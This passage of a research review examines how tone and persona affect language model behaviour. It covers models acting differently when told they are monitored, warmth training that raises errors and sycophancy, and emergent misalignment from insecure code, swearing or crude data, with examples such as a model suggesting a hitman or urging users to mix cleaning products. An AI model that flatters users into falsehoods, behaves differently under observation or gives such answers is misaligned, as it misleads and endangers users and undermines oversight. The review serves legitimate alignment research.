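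The equivalent for a chat model is to keep the user's wording the same and change only the information the model has about the user. A weak version occurs in everyday use when someone asks, in dense academic prose, for an explanation of tides that a six-year-old would follow, and the model answers in short, simple sentences. So models can write for a listener whose own writing isn't in the conversation. But here the user has asked for the change, and audience design is about changes that speakers make without being asked.

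### Telling a model who is watching

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) described the audience to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without asking it to change its style. In each of 100 sessions, four copies of the model debated for ten rounds whether AI is conscious. The system prompt described who, if anyone, was observing them, and each description was used in 20 sessions. The researchers mainly measured the ratio of different words to total words, and how much it rose between the first and last rounds.

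| What the prompt told the models | Rise in the ratio | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are being monitored and evaluated (by nobody in particular) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system is monitoring and evaluating you | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience, but nobody is monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

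Only one difference in vocabulary was statistically significant, despite the tidy order of the results. It was between models monitored by university researchers and models that merely had them as an audience. The gap between monitored and unmonitored models, the subject of the paper's title, could be due to chance. So could the gap between human and automated monitors, from which Covas and Hidalgo Toledo draw conclusions about using AI to audit AI.

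The ratio is an imperfect measure because it tends to fall as a text gets longer and words start to repeat, and average lengths for whole sessions can't show whether messages grew or shrank between the first round and the last. Each condition also had only one prompt, so an effect could come from a detail of the prompt's wording. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report that two separate runs agreed almost perfectly, but this agreement is suspiciously close. Given how much individual sessions varied, averages from two runs of 20 should typically differ by around two percentage points, but for three of the four conditions they were identical to one decimal place.

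The result for message length is firmer. Models with an audience of researchers wrote messages about 3% longer than models in every other condition, a significant difference. No researcher had written anything in the debate for them to copy, so this is some evidence that describing a listener to a model can slightly affect its style.

### Steady audiences and steady voices

If the voice follows the listener, similar users should get a similar voice, and an observer could easily mistake the users' consistency for the model's. A developer's own staff probably write tidy, polite test questions, so tidy, polite replies would be poor evidence of how the model sounds on a gaming site. To find out how much of the consistency comes from the model, researchers could give several models the same tasks in the words of very different users, then compare the variation between users with the variation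 between models.

Bell expects speakers to differ from one another more than any one of them adjusts to a listener, so his theory doesn't predict that users would override an assistant's own style. Even the travel agent, who was trying hard, moved only about halfway toward her clients' speech. The corpus studies found that chat models also keep much of their own grammar when imitating someone else's prose. The listener seems to account for shifts from a speaker's usual style better than for the usual style itself.

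Reinhart and colleagues suggested that raters' preferences explain some of the differences between models. If so, a baseline voice that stays the same across millions of users could still be following the raters, whose preferences were fixed before any of those users arrived. A developer could test whether it does by repeating the post-training with different raters and changing nothing else.

Following a listener's style is also different from following their opinions. The travel agent pronounced her "t"s differently for an unskilled worker but presumably quoted the same fares, whereas the participants in Higgins and Rholes's experiments changed what they said about a man to suit the listener. Convergence scores don't measure this difference. When a user writes "That's not right", the replies "You're right, it isn't" and "I've checked, and it's not a mistake" both raise the score because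 they contain a negative word. Researchers have to check a model's answers against the facts to learn whether it has followed the user's opinion as well as their wording.

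## Does a warmer tone make a model less truthful?

Researchers can test whether a style affects truthfulness by training a model to use a different tone, keeping the information in the training answers the same, and then checking whether its answers are accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran this test for a warm tone in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

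Ibrahim and colleagues expected warmth to reduce accuracy because it often does in people. People tell white lies and avoid contradicting a friend who is having a hard time, and in Brown and Levinson's theory a correction threatens the hearer's face. If warm wording and this kind of accommodation often occur together in human writing, a language model could learn them together. Training it to use warmer wording might then also make it more accommodating, especially when the right answer would contradict the user. The persona selection model leads to a similar prediction, but it assumes that the language model takes on a character with these habits, while Ibrahim and colleagues' hypothesis requires only that the habits occur together in text.

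### How the researchers made models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from ShareGPT, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled equally from six kinds of request, including factual questions, creative writing and advice, so that the models wouldn't learn to be warm in only one kind of task. They told GPT-4o to make each reply warmer while keeping its exact meaning and factual accuracy, then compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals.

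They then fine-tuned five chat models on the rewritten conversations: two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o. To measure warmth, they calculated how much more probable a reply was, according to a small language model, after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new models warmer. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models at that point.

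The rewriting may have changed more than tone. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the warmth instructions, which describe writing like the user's "closest and most supportive friend". They call for contractions and an inclusive "we", which are matters of style, but also for reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. Validating a feeling is different from agreeing with a claim, but the two are easy to confuse. For example, "You're right to be worried about that vaccine" validates the worry and also suggests that the vaccine is unsafe.

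### What the warm models got wrong

The test questions came from four sets: trivia (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), disinformation such as conspiracy theories (Disinfo), and medical exam questions reworded as a user's questions about a relative (MedQA). Each set supplied 500 questions except Disinfo, which has 125. The models gave open-ended answers, GPT-4o marked them, and humans checked a sample.

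The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the set. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated the figures for all four sets with statistical models that adjust for differences between models and sets.

| Questions | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |
| Disinfo | 5.4 |
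| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| All four sets | 7.43 |
| All four, user expresses admiration or deference | 5.24 |
| All four, user expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| All four, user states a false belief | 11 |
| All four, user states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The errors were often evasive. In a plain-language summary, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the claim a hoax, but a warm one might reply that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

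The article's abstract gives a much higher figure, a rise of 10 to 30 points, which Ibrahim and colleagues don't explain. It presumably refers to the worst combinations of model, question set and message, since the average effect on plain questions is 7.43 points and even the averages for sad or mistaken users are near the bottom of the range. Results also varied a great deal. Qwen, for instance, lost far more accuracy than GPT-4o. The average is a better guide to what a typical user would experience. It is still a large effect, because the original models made few mistakes on some of the sets. Errors rose by about 60% on average relative to each set's original error rate.

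To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a wrong answer to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was already about 7 points when the user hadn't suggested an answer, so only about 4 of the 11 points come from extra sycophancy.

The accommodation hypothesis explains those 4 points better than the other 7. A question about Hitler's escape to Argentina may hint at the answer the user hopes for, but a question about a brother's symptoms usually doesn't. Yet errors rose most on the medical questions. Perhaps the training also made models less careful in general, or perhaps the warm style took up space the original models used for reasoning about the symptoms.

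### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the warm models had lost other abilities. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (MMLU) and on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The warm models had therefore kept most of their knowledge, even though they gave more wrong answers in conversation.

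Reply length explains little of the warm models' higher error rate. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and the originals 877, and longer replies were slightly more accurate, by 0.32 points per 100 characters. After adjustment for length, warmth training still added 6.99 points to the error rate. However, the adjustment doesn't account for how much of each reply expressed sympathy.

The most important check repeated the training with a cold tone. The researchers had the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then fine-tuned Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. An earlier version of the article, *Training language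 models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), included this check for only two of the models.

The comparison between warm and cold training is less well controlled for GPT-4o than for Qwen and Llama, which had identical settings for both tones. GPT-4o's cold training was unstable, so the researchers used a lower learning rate for it, and each training step changed the model less. That could reduce the damage from training whatever the tone. Ibrahim and colleagues also acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

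Finally, they put the warmth instructions into a system prompt without training the models. Accuracy often fell, as it had with training, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. The largest came when users stated false beliefs, with accuracy falling 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama. Shi and colleagues later used the same instructions with two other models, whose mathematics scores moved in opposite directions. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 91.5% to 84.6%, while the small Llama's rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, probably because the long instructions helped it organise its reasoning. A warm prompt can evidently change a model's performance for reasons unrelated to politeness.

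### Training without any change of tone

Shi and colleagues argue that these checks leave out an obvious comparison with a model fine-tuned on the original conversations. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on 15,870 unmodified ShareGPT conversations, and also on warm rewrites of the same conversations. The table shows the change in accuracy on three of their eleven tests, averaged over the three models.

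| Test | Original replies (points) | Warm rewrites (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on the original replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues blame "distribution shift", a mismatch between the training data and the tests. ShareGPT consists of rambling conversations, whereas the tests consist mostly of single, precise questions. Another possible cause is that the replies, which came from an older ChatGPT, may be worse than what the newer models would have written.

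A little algebra helps to compare the two studies. Let *f* be the effect of fine-tuning on the conversations at all, *w* the additional effect of warmth and *c* the additional effect of coldness. If these effects simply add up, then

change after warm training = f + w

change after cold training = f + c

change after training on the original replies = f

Ibrahim and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to be warm clearly reduced their accuracy, while fine-tuning them to be cold left it about the same or improved it. Warmth must therefore be worse for accuracy than coldness. This answers part of the objection, because fine-tuning alone would have harmed both sets of models. But coldness may have improved accuracy and hidden some damage from fine-tuning, in which case warmth itself would account for less than the full 7.43 points.

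Shi and colleagues measured *f* directly and found that *w* was close to zero on these three tests. But their *f* is probably larger than the one in the earlier study, because they used nearly ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for the open models. They also had no cold version, and a newer model wrote their warm replies, so those replies differ from the originals in author as well as tone.

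Shi and colleagues' tests may also have missed the effect. They used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also did well on multiple-choice questions. A model can pick the right option from a list and still give a sad user a misleading answer. TriviaQA required a written answer, but Shi and colleagues counted only exact matches, so a correct answer in different words could be marked wrong.

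### Honesty under pressure

Shi and colleagues' strongest evidence that warmth can do harm comes from a second experiment. They built two versions of a smaller training set, with 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Every answer in the first version was warm, while the second used a tone suited to the task: direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for mental health.

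Matching the data to the tests removed most of the earlier damage. After uniformly warm training, TruthfulQA scores were unchanged in two models and 2 points lower in the third. But all three models scored lower on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states when asked plainly, and so comes close to testing epistemic commitment.

| Model | Honesty before training | After uniform warmth | After tone matched to task |
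|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

These results don't fit well with the paper's title, since the uniformly warm model was the least honest of the three versions in every row. Similarly, when Shi and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model for empathy in reinforcement learning, its scores on both MASK and TriviaQA fell by about 6 points, though this was a single training run.

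The MASK results deserve limited weight. Shi and colleagues used only 125 prompts, so a difference of less than about 11 points, such as Qwen's 9-point fall, could easily be chance. GPT-4o also wrote the two sets of training answers separately, instead of rewriting one set in two tones. When told to be a supportive friend, it may have agreed with mistaken users more often, in which case the models learned to give in to users from the content of the answers rather than their tone. Again, there was no neutral version for comparison.

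The ShareGPT experiment complicates the arguments on both sides. All three models scored higher on MASK after training on the warm rewrites than after training on the original replies. But Qwen's score rose by 32 points after training on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so factors other than warmth clearly affect the score.

The two studies' results also differ for emotional users. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to their test questions, and honesty on MASK improved by 5 to 24 points in all six model versions they tested. Medical reasoning got worse in five of the six, partly because the original Llama sometimes directed distressed users to crisis services instead of answering the question. Distress seems to make models more cautious on some tasks and less accurate on others, a more complicated pattern than simple accommodation.

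Tone probably has some effect on accuracy in open-ended conversation, because the cold models did better than the warm ones on the same conversations. It is much less certain how much of the 7.43 points comes from warmth, because neither study compared warm rewrites with neutral rewrites by the same writer.

### Separating warmth from agreement

A test for sycophancy has to distinguish it from friendliness, or it will rate warm models as sycophantic whatever the content of their replies. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for calling a reply sycophantic. The user must reveal a belief, preference or self-image, the reply must move towards it, and the move must make the reply less sound, for example by leaving out a needed correction. Sympathy for someone who has failed an exam meets at most the first two conditions, while telling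 them without evidence that the exam was unfair meets all three.

Measurements inside models support this distinction. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compares the directions in a model's activations that correspond to praising users and to agreeing with their false claims. The two directions are almost at right angles in every layer, so a model can in principle do more of one without the other. Training could still increase both, because the same reply can praise a user and agree with a false claim.

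*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) changed warmth and sycophancy directly, by adding or subtracting the corresponding directions in a small Llama 2 chat model. Adding warmth left sycophancy almost unchanged, at 84.5% compared with 85.0%. This is weak evidence that warmth is harmless, because sycophancy was already so high and the warmth score rose by only 4.5 points. Subtracting sycophancy lowered it to 46.0%, but also lowered warmth from 61.5% to 26.5%. A method that reduces the overlap between the two directions kept warmth at about 43%, with sycophancy at 51.5%. Warmth and sycophancy were therefore partly separable in this model, but reducing sycophancy still lowered warmth somewhat.

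OpenAI ran into the same problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later made GPT-5 warmer, with more phrases like "good question". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the company's internal tests found no increase in flattery. If so, a few friendly phrases needn't make a model flatter people more, but that finding concerns flattery, not factual accuracy.

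Anthropic found signs of a trade-off when it had newer Claude models continue conversations, some possibly sycophantic, that older models had begun. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic attributes this partly to warmth. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which users sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. Yet Opus did very well on another sycophancy test, in which it wrote all of its own side of the conversation. A friendlier model may avoid sycophancy in a new conversation but be worse at changing course in one that is already sycophantic.

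Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible sources for the trade-off. Warmth and honesty may often conflict in human conversations, and models may learn this conflict by imitation. Or the raters who judge replies in post-training may prefer warm answers to correct ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and Bijith, 2026) provides some support for the first explanation. It measured sycophancy at each major stage of training for three open models, using three tests. Sycophancy was usually well established before the stage that uses people's preferences. That stage increased it in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. But raters could have influenced the earlier stages indirectly, because developers often train new models on answers from older ones.

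### Playing an agreeable character

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) changed the persona a model plays rather than how it is trained. They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and tested them on 13 small open models. They measured how agreeable each persona was by having the models complete a 40-item personality questionnaire in character. They then gave the models 4,950 messages in which a user states an opinion and invites agreement, typically with a question like "Don't you agree?"

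In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed with users more often. The correlation was as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1. Of the other four models, one agreed with everything regardless of persona, and the largest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of −0.48.

In the same nine models, the average persona was less sycophantic than the default assistant, agreeing with users less often. Llama, for example, agreed 36% of the time by default and 5% of the time on average with a persona. The default assistant also agreed more often than most of the individual characters, including many that were meant to be pleasant. Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit character gives a model something to keep to.

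The study fits the view that a voice brings a character with it, but it can't separate the effect of voice from that of other traits. The descriptions covered each persona's background and temperament as well as manner of speaking, so a model could have been following an instruction to be accommodating. A program also classified the replies by looking for keywords, and the messages asked for opinions, which often have no correct answer. A model could agree that dogs make better pets than cats, for example, without being less truthful.

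### Crossing tone with content

To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to vary tone and content independently. They could collect conversations in which users make mistakes and have a single writer reply to each conversation in every combination of three tones and two kinds of content. The table gives invented replies to a user who has a cold and plans to finish an old packet of antibiotics.

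| Tone | Corrects the mistake | Lets the mistake pass |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Poor you, colds are miserable! Antibiotics won't help with this one, though, because it's a virus." | "Poor you, colds are miserable! I hope the antibiotics have you back on your feet soon." |
| Neutral | "Antibiotics don't work on colds, because a virus causes them." | "Antibiotics usually come with instructions on the packet." |
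| Cold | "No. Colds are viral. Antibiotics do nothing." | "Follow the packet." |

The neutral replies are essential, and the same writer should produce them and the others so that only the tone differs. Fine-tuning a separate copy of a model on each of the six sets, with identical settings and several repetitions, would show how much damage comes from fine-tuning itself. A third set of conversations, in which the user makes no mistake, would be the fairest test of tone alone, because the replies contain no examples of correcting users or giving way to them.

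The models would then answer new questions in their own words, some from users who suggest a wrong answer and some from users who suggest the right one. The second group helps separate sycophancy from carelessness, because a sycophantic model does better when the user is right, whereas a model that has become careless does worse either way. The researchers would also have to score warmth and accuracy separately. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, developed a similar test over ten-turn conversations, scoring sycophancy separately from how well the model acknowledges the user's feelings. The eight models they tested tended to give way under sustained pressure, while instructions to put accuracy first made them cold and dismissive.

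If warm training on conversations without mistakes made models give way to users more than neutral training did, a warm voice would by default make a model somewhat more accommodating. If only replies that let mistakes pass had this effect, whatever their tone, Ibrahim and colleagues' models probably learned to give way from something in the rewrites other than warmth. Warm training could also make models give way more when the conversations contain no mistakes, but not when the warm replies correct mistakes, as the persona selection model would predict.

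## Does rough or odd language change a model's values?

Warm prose is close to the assistant register, so training a model to write it is a fairly small change. To follow up the discovery of emergent misalignment, other researchers have trained models on language that assistants normally avoid, such as swearing and toilet humour.

### Insecure code and its controls

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, an experiment they first reported in 2025. Each reply in the training data was code with a security flaw that the user wasn't warned about. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to misbehave on unrelated subjects. When a user said they were fed up with their husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a set of open questions,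 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts who were surveyed failed to predict this result.

Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. A third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a security class. None of the three became misaligned in the same broad way.

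The teaching version changed only the requests, so the wording of the replies wasn't the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the cause is the intention a reply implies. Giving a teacher a flawed example is helpful, while hiding a flaw in code someone plans to use is a betrayal. The persona selection model leads to the same prediction.

Research on emergent misalignment concerns the conduct a model is trained on, and it doesn't show that an unusual register has any effect. OpenAI later found that training a model on wrong answers in any of many narrow subjects also causes emergent misalignment, while training on correct answers does not. To test whether rough language alone can cause it, researchers need training answers that are rough but otherwise unobjectionable.

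The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers more often when Betley and colleagues asked it to answer in Python strings or JSON, a data format. Some models gave such answers only when the format of the questions resembled their training data, so a test in ordinary chat could have missed the problem.

### Factual answers with added swearing

Hunter (2025) tested rough language directly in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. Swearing was a good choice because the chat models Hunter tried swore only when asked outright, not when told to imitate a sailor or a drill sergeant.

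Hunter had a model write factual answers about topics chosen at random from Wikipedia's article titles. A second model rewrote the answers with frequent swearing, under instructions to preserve the facts and stay helpful. Two models then screened each rewrite and rejected it if it insulted the reader, added speculation or disparaged a people or place. About 2,000 answers passed both checks, and Hunter read 30 of them to confirm that the quality was satisfactory.

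Hunter fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the rewritten answers and another on the originals. Both models answered the open questions from the insecure-code study, and an automated judge rated their answers. Hunter read the 75 answers with the worst ratings and found 10 that were clearly malicious and 2 that were selfish but not malicious. The model trained on the original answers gave no malicious answers.

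In one of the worst cases, the user offered to grant a wish and the model demanded the name and location of a woman who had "skipped out" on it. Many other answers were merely eccentric, such as wishing for the FBI's file on The Doors, or to talk about *Breaking Bad* instead of whatever users ask about. As ruler of the world, the model often proposed far-left policies, such as a global minimum wage. Hunter thought all the answers suited the kind of person who swears a lot, whereas models trained on insecure code can seem "cartoonishly evil".

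The insults may be the best evidence that changing the model's style also changed its conduct. The screening was supposed to remove hostility towards the reader, yet the trained model called users names. It seems to have learned to behave like a rude speaker mainly from the vocabulary, although the screening may have missed some insults.

Screening examples one at a time also can't guarantee that training on them is safe. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models trained on examples that were all appropriate in their own context, then tested in another context where the same behaviour was inappropriate. On gender equality, misalignment rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model.

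The evidence for malice is weaker. The 75 answers came from a larger set, so 10 out of 75 isn't the model's rate of malice. Hunter did most of the marking, relatives checked 10 of the verdicts, and the swearing made it obvious which model had written an answer. The comparison model also trained on all the original answers, including those whose rewrites had failed the screening, which Hunter considers a minor flaw.

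Hunter also raises the possibility that training changed only how often the model swears. After a swear word, any model may continue as such texts usually do. Hunter proposes testing this by giving an untrained copy the beginning of an answer, up to the first swear word, and letting it finish. If the untrained copy became just as hostile, training would have changed little except vocabulary, and the hostility would depend on the words already in the answer.

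### Judges that mark down tone

Hunter's first automated judge gave a foul-mouthed but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault 10 out of 100. Hunter switched to another judge and told it to ignore tone and rate only content and intent. A check on 500 answers from the training data showed that the bias had shrunk but not disappeared. It was stronger when the whole manner was gruff or cheeky than when an answer differed from a polite one only in its swear words.

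Even with these instructions, the judge gave the worst possible score, 0, to the request for the FBI file, the demand for the woman's whereabouts, and a reply that swore at a bored user while offering to help. The swearing reply could do far less harm than the other two.

Such a bias can create an apparent change in values. Let *m* be the share of answers that are really harmful and *b* the share of harmless answers that the judge condemns for their tone. If the judge catches every harmful answer, then

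reported rate = m + b × (1 − m)

Suppose a polite model and a swearing model each give harmful answers 2% of the time, and the judge wrongly marks 15% of the swearing model's harmless answers as harmful but none of the polite model's. The measured rate of harmful answers would be 2% for the polite model and 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.98 = 16.7% for the swearing one. Researchers who relied on this judge would conclude that swearing had made the model about eight times as harmful.

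The opposite mistake is possible too. A judge biased toward a calm, orderly manner might miss the danger in the invented reply that recommends rest and ibuprofen for signs of a heart attack. Hunter didn't test for this, but it would matter more for ordinary chat models, since most of them are polite.

Any study that infers values from text has this problem to some degree. It is less serious when the judge can compare the reply with a correct answer, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests of warm models, or when researchers can check what an agent did to a file. For open questions, researchers could have the judge rate harmless answers in both tones, estimate *b* from the difference, and correct the reported rate. They would still have to decide what counts as tone, because swearing at a user, unlike swearing about a seed vault, is also a way of treating that person.

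### Unpopular tastes and crude answers

Two other experiments from 2025 used training data that was odd but apparently harmless. Woodruff had noticed that misaligned models tend to express a preference for unpopular music, art and architecture. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed such tastes. The trained model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the insecure-code study. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, had a notably smaller effect. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the answers were mild and gave long explanations.

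These answers differ from ordinary ones in the opinions they state, so the experiment isn't a test of style. But it does show that training data can affect a model's conduct without containing any bad conduct. A commenter asked whether the model had become evil or had just learned to say unpopular things, and suggested testing it with career advice. Claude considers "follow your passion" poor advice, an unpopular but arguably helpful opinion. A model that had learned to give unpopular opinions should also reject the advice, whereas one that had learned to be harmful might recommend it.

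In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) trained the small model GPT-4.1-nano on 200 answers that were correct but mentioned excrement wherever possible. One answer, for example, advised a new cat owner to buy a litter box. The trained model occasionally gave harmful answers, such as encouraging users to mix household cleaning products. A control model, trained on ordinary answers to the same questions, did so less often. A researcher on the insecure-code study warned that fine-tuning on harmless data can by itself produce misalignment rates of 1–2%, which makes the control essential.

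### Whether any unfamiliar data would do

Swearing, bad taste and toilet humour are unusual in a chat model's answers. Perhaps any unfamiliar training data weakens the habits that post-training instilled, and the misbehaviour is what remains without them. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues something similar about insecure code. The retrained GPT-4o it describes sounded more human and less inhibited. The model answered that it would make kindness mandatory if it ruled the world, and it answered a question about God as if it were a Muslim. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated such answers much more likely than its own to have come from a person.

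The same post admits that some results don't fit. The model trained on secure code also became less coherent, but it didn't become misaligned. Betley and colleagues found further evidence against the idea when they trained a base model, which has no post-training to weaken. It often gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, while a base model trained on secure code did not. But the researchers had to put the questions inside a program, because the model responded to everything with code.

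Unfamiliarity is a more serious rival explanation for the effect of the crude answers. Developers can measure it by the *loss* at the start of fine-tuning, which is higher when the model gives the training answers a lower probability. The loss on Bostock's crude answers started at about twice the loss on the ordinary ones, so the crude model had to change more. A follow-up, *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, kept the crude theme but rewrote the answers in mystical language, so that the farmer spreading manure became "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth".

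| Training answers | Starting loss (nats) | Harmful answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 3 | Fewer than after crude answers |
| Crude | About 6 | Rare, but more than in the control |
| Crude and mystical | About 7 | Fewer than after crude answers |

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain the damage, because the mystical answers were the most surprising training data and didn't cause the most harm. A commenter objected that the model had mainly learned to sound mystical and that its training answers were useless as advice. This weakens the claim that mystical language counteracted the effect of crudeness, but it doesn't change which data caused the most harm. A model that responds to an offer of power with "All power is illusion" may also have fewer chances to say anything dangerous.

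Hunter also fine-tuned a model on answers in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that chat models rarely use by default. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, a later draft by Hunter, describes this model as aligned but doesn't report how often it misbehaved. If a full evaluation confirmed that the model is aligned, this would suggest that leaving the assistant register isn't harmful in itself. Swearing, crude jokes and unpopular tastes all suggest a speaker who doesn't mind offending people or being disliked, which is a likelier cause of misalignment than unfamiliarity alone.

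### One direction or several

In the same draft, Hunter examined whether swearing and harmful advice cause the same change inside a model. Hunter extracted a direction for misalignment from the activations of each of six fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and compared the directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

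| Training data | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice, in two groups' versions | 0.853 |
| Risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice | 0.746 |
| Swearing and malicious code | 0.412 |
| Swearing and bad medical advice | −0.235 |

Hunter concludes that there are at least three separate mechanisms, and that swearing belongs with malicious code in a persona-related cluster. OpenAI research also supports a role for personas. According to Hunter, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found a "toxic persona" feature that is strongly active in misaligned models, and others for sarcasm and understatement that vary with the training data.

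The clusters are less certain than the table suggests. Hunter trained both the swearing model and the malicious-code model, and other groups trained the rest, so those two may be similar partly because of how Hunter trained them. Each type of data except medical advice had only one training run, as Hunter confirmed under an earlier note, *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*. The draft's introduction also describes a dominant shared component, which its results contradict.

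Other work has found more in common between different kinds of training. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that different narrow tasks change a model's parameters in similar directions. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that a direction from one misaligned model can reduce misbehaviour in models trained on other data. It also describes a direction that has a similarity of only 0.04 to the main one but has similar effects later in the network. Directions nearly at right angles can lead to the same behaviour, so Hunter's comparison can't establish that the mechanisms are independent.

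### One score, several profiles

Differences in behaviour are easier to interpret. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE that scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and abusive content. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. For each behaviour they calculated

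shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people in 60% of cases before training and 76% afterwards, the rate rose by 16 of a possible 40 percentage points, a shift of 0.40. This measure makes behaviours with different starting rates easier to compare. Domingues and colleagues also trained models on good answers, mostly to the same prompts, to check that the harmful training answers were responsible, and found shifts near zero.

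They then compared these profiles with the usual single score, the share of misaligned answers to eight open questions. The single score indicated fairly well how much a model's behaviour had changed, but it was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, the typical pair differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, four times the difference expected from the choice of test questions. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a score of 0.00 on the usual questions, even though discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Fine-tuning on one set of wrong mathematics answers also gave a score of 0.00, although deception had shifted by 0.31.

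The newest models changed least. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral 3 but 0.079 for Gemma 4 and 0.001 for Qwen3.8, although the fine-tuning method may have been able to change only a little of Qwen's unusual network. Hunter's results from an older Llama model may therefore not apply to current models.

EMERGE's collection includes the crude answers and the unpopular tastes, but neither was among the 13 datasets tested, and it has no swearing dataset. A profile of separate scores would be useful for a model that swears, because abusive language could raise a single overall score without any change in honesty. EMERGE's judges compare replies with a reference answer or known fact when they score deception, sycophancy, discrimination and false information, which leaves less room for a bias against tone. If training on swearing raised only the score for abusive content, the model might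 have learned little more than bad manners. A higher deception score would mean that the training had also changed the model's honesty, which users can't judge from its tone.

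## What changes when the assistant persona drifts

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, but a model can also leave the assistant register during a single conversation. Researchers call this *persona drift*. Because the parameters stay the same, drift offers another way to test the link between voice and values.

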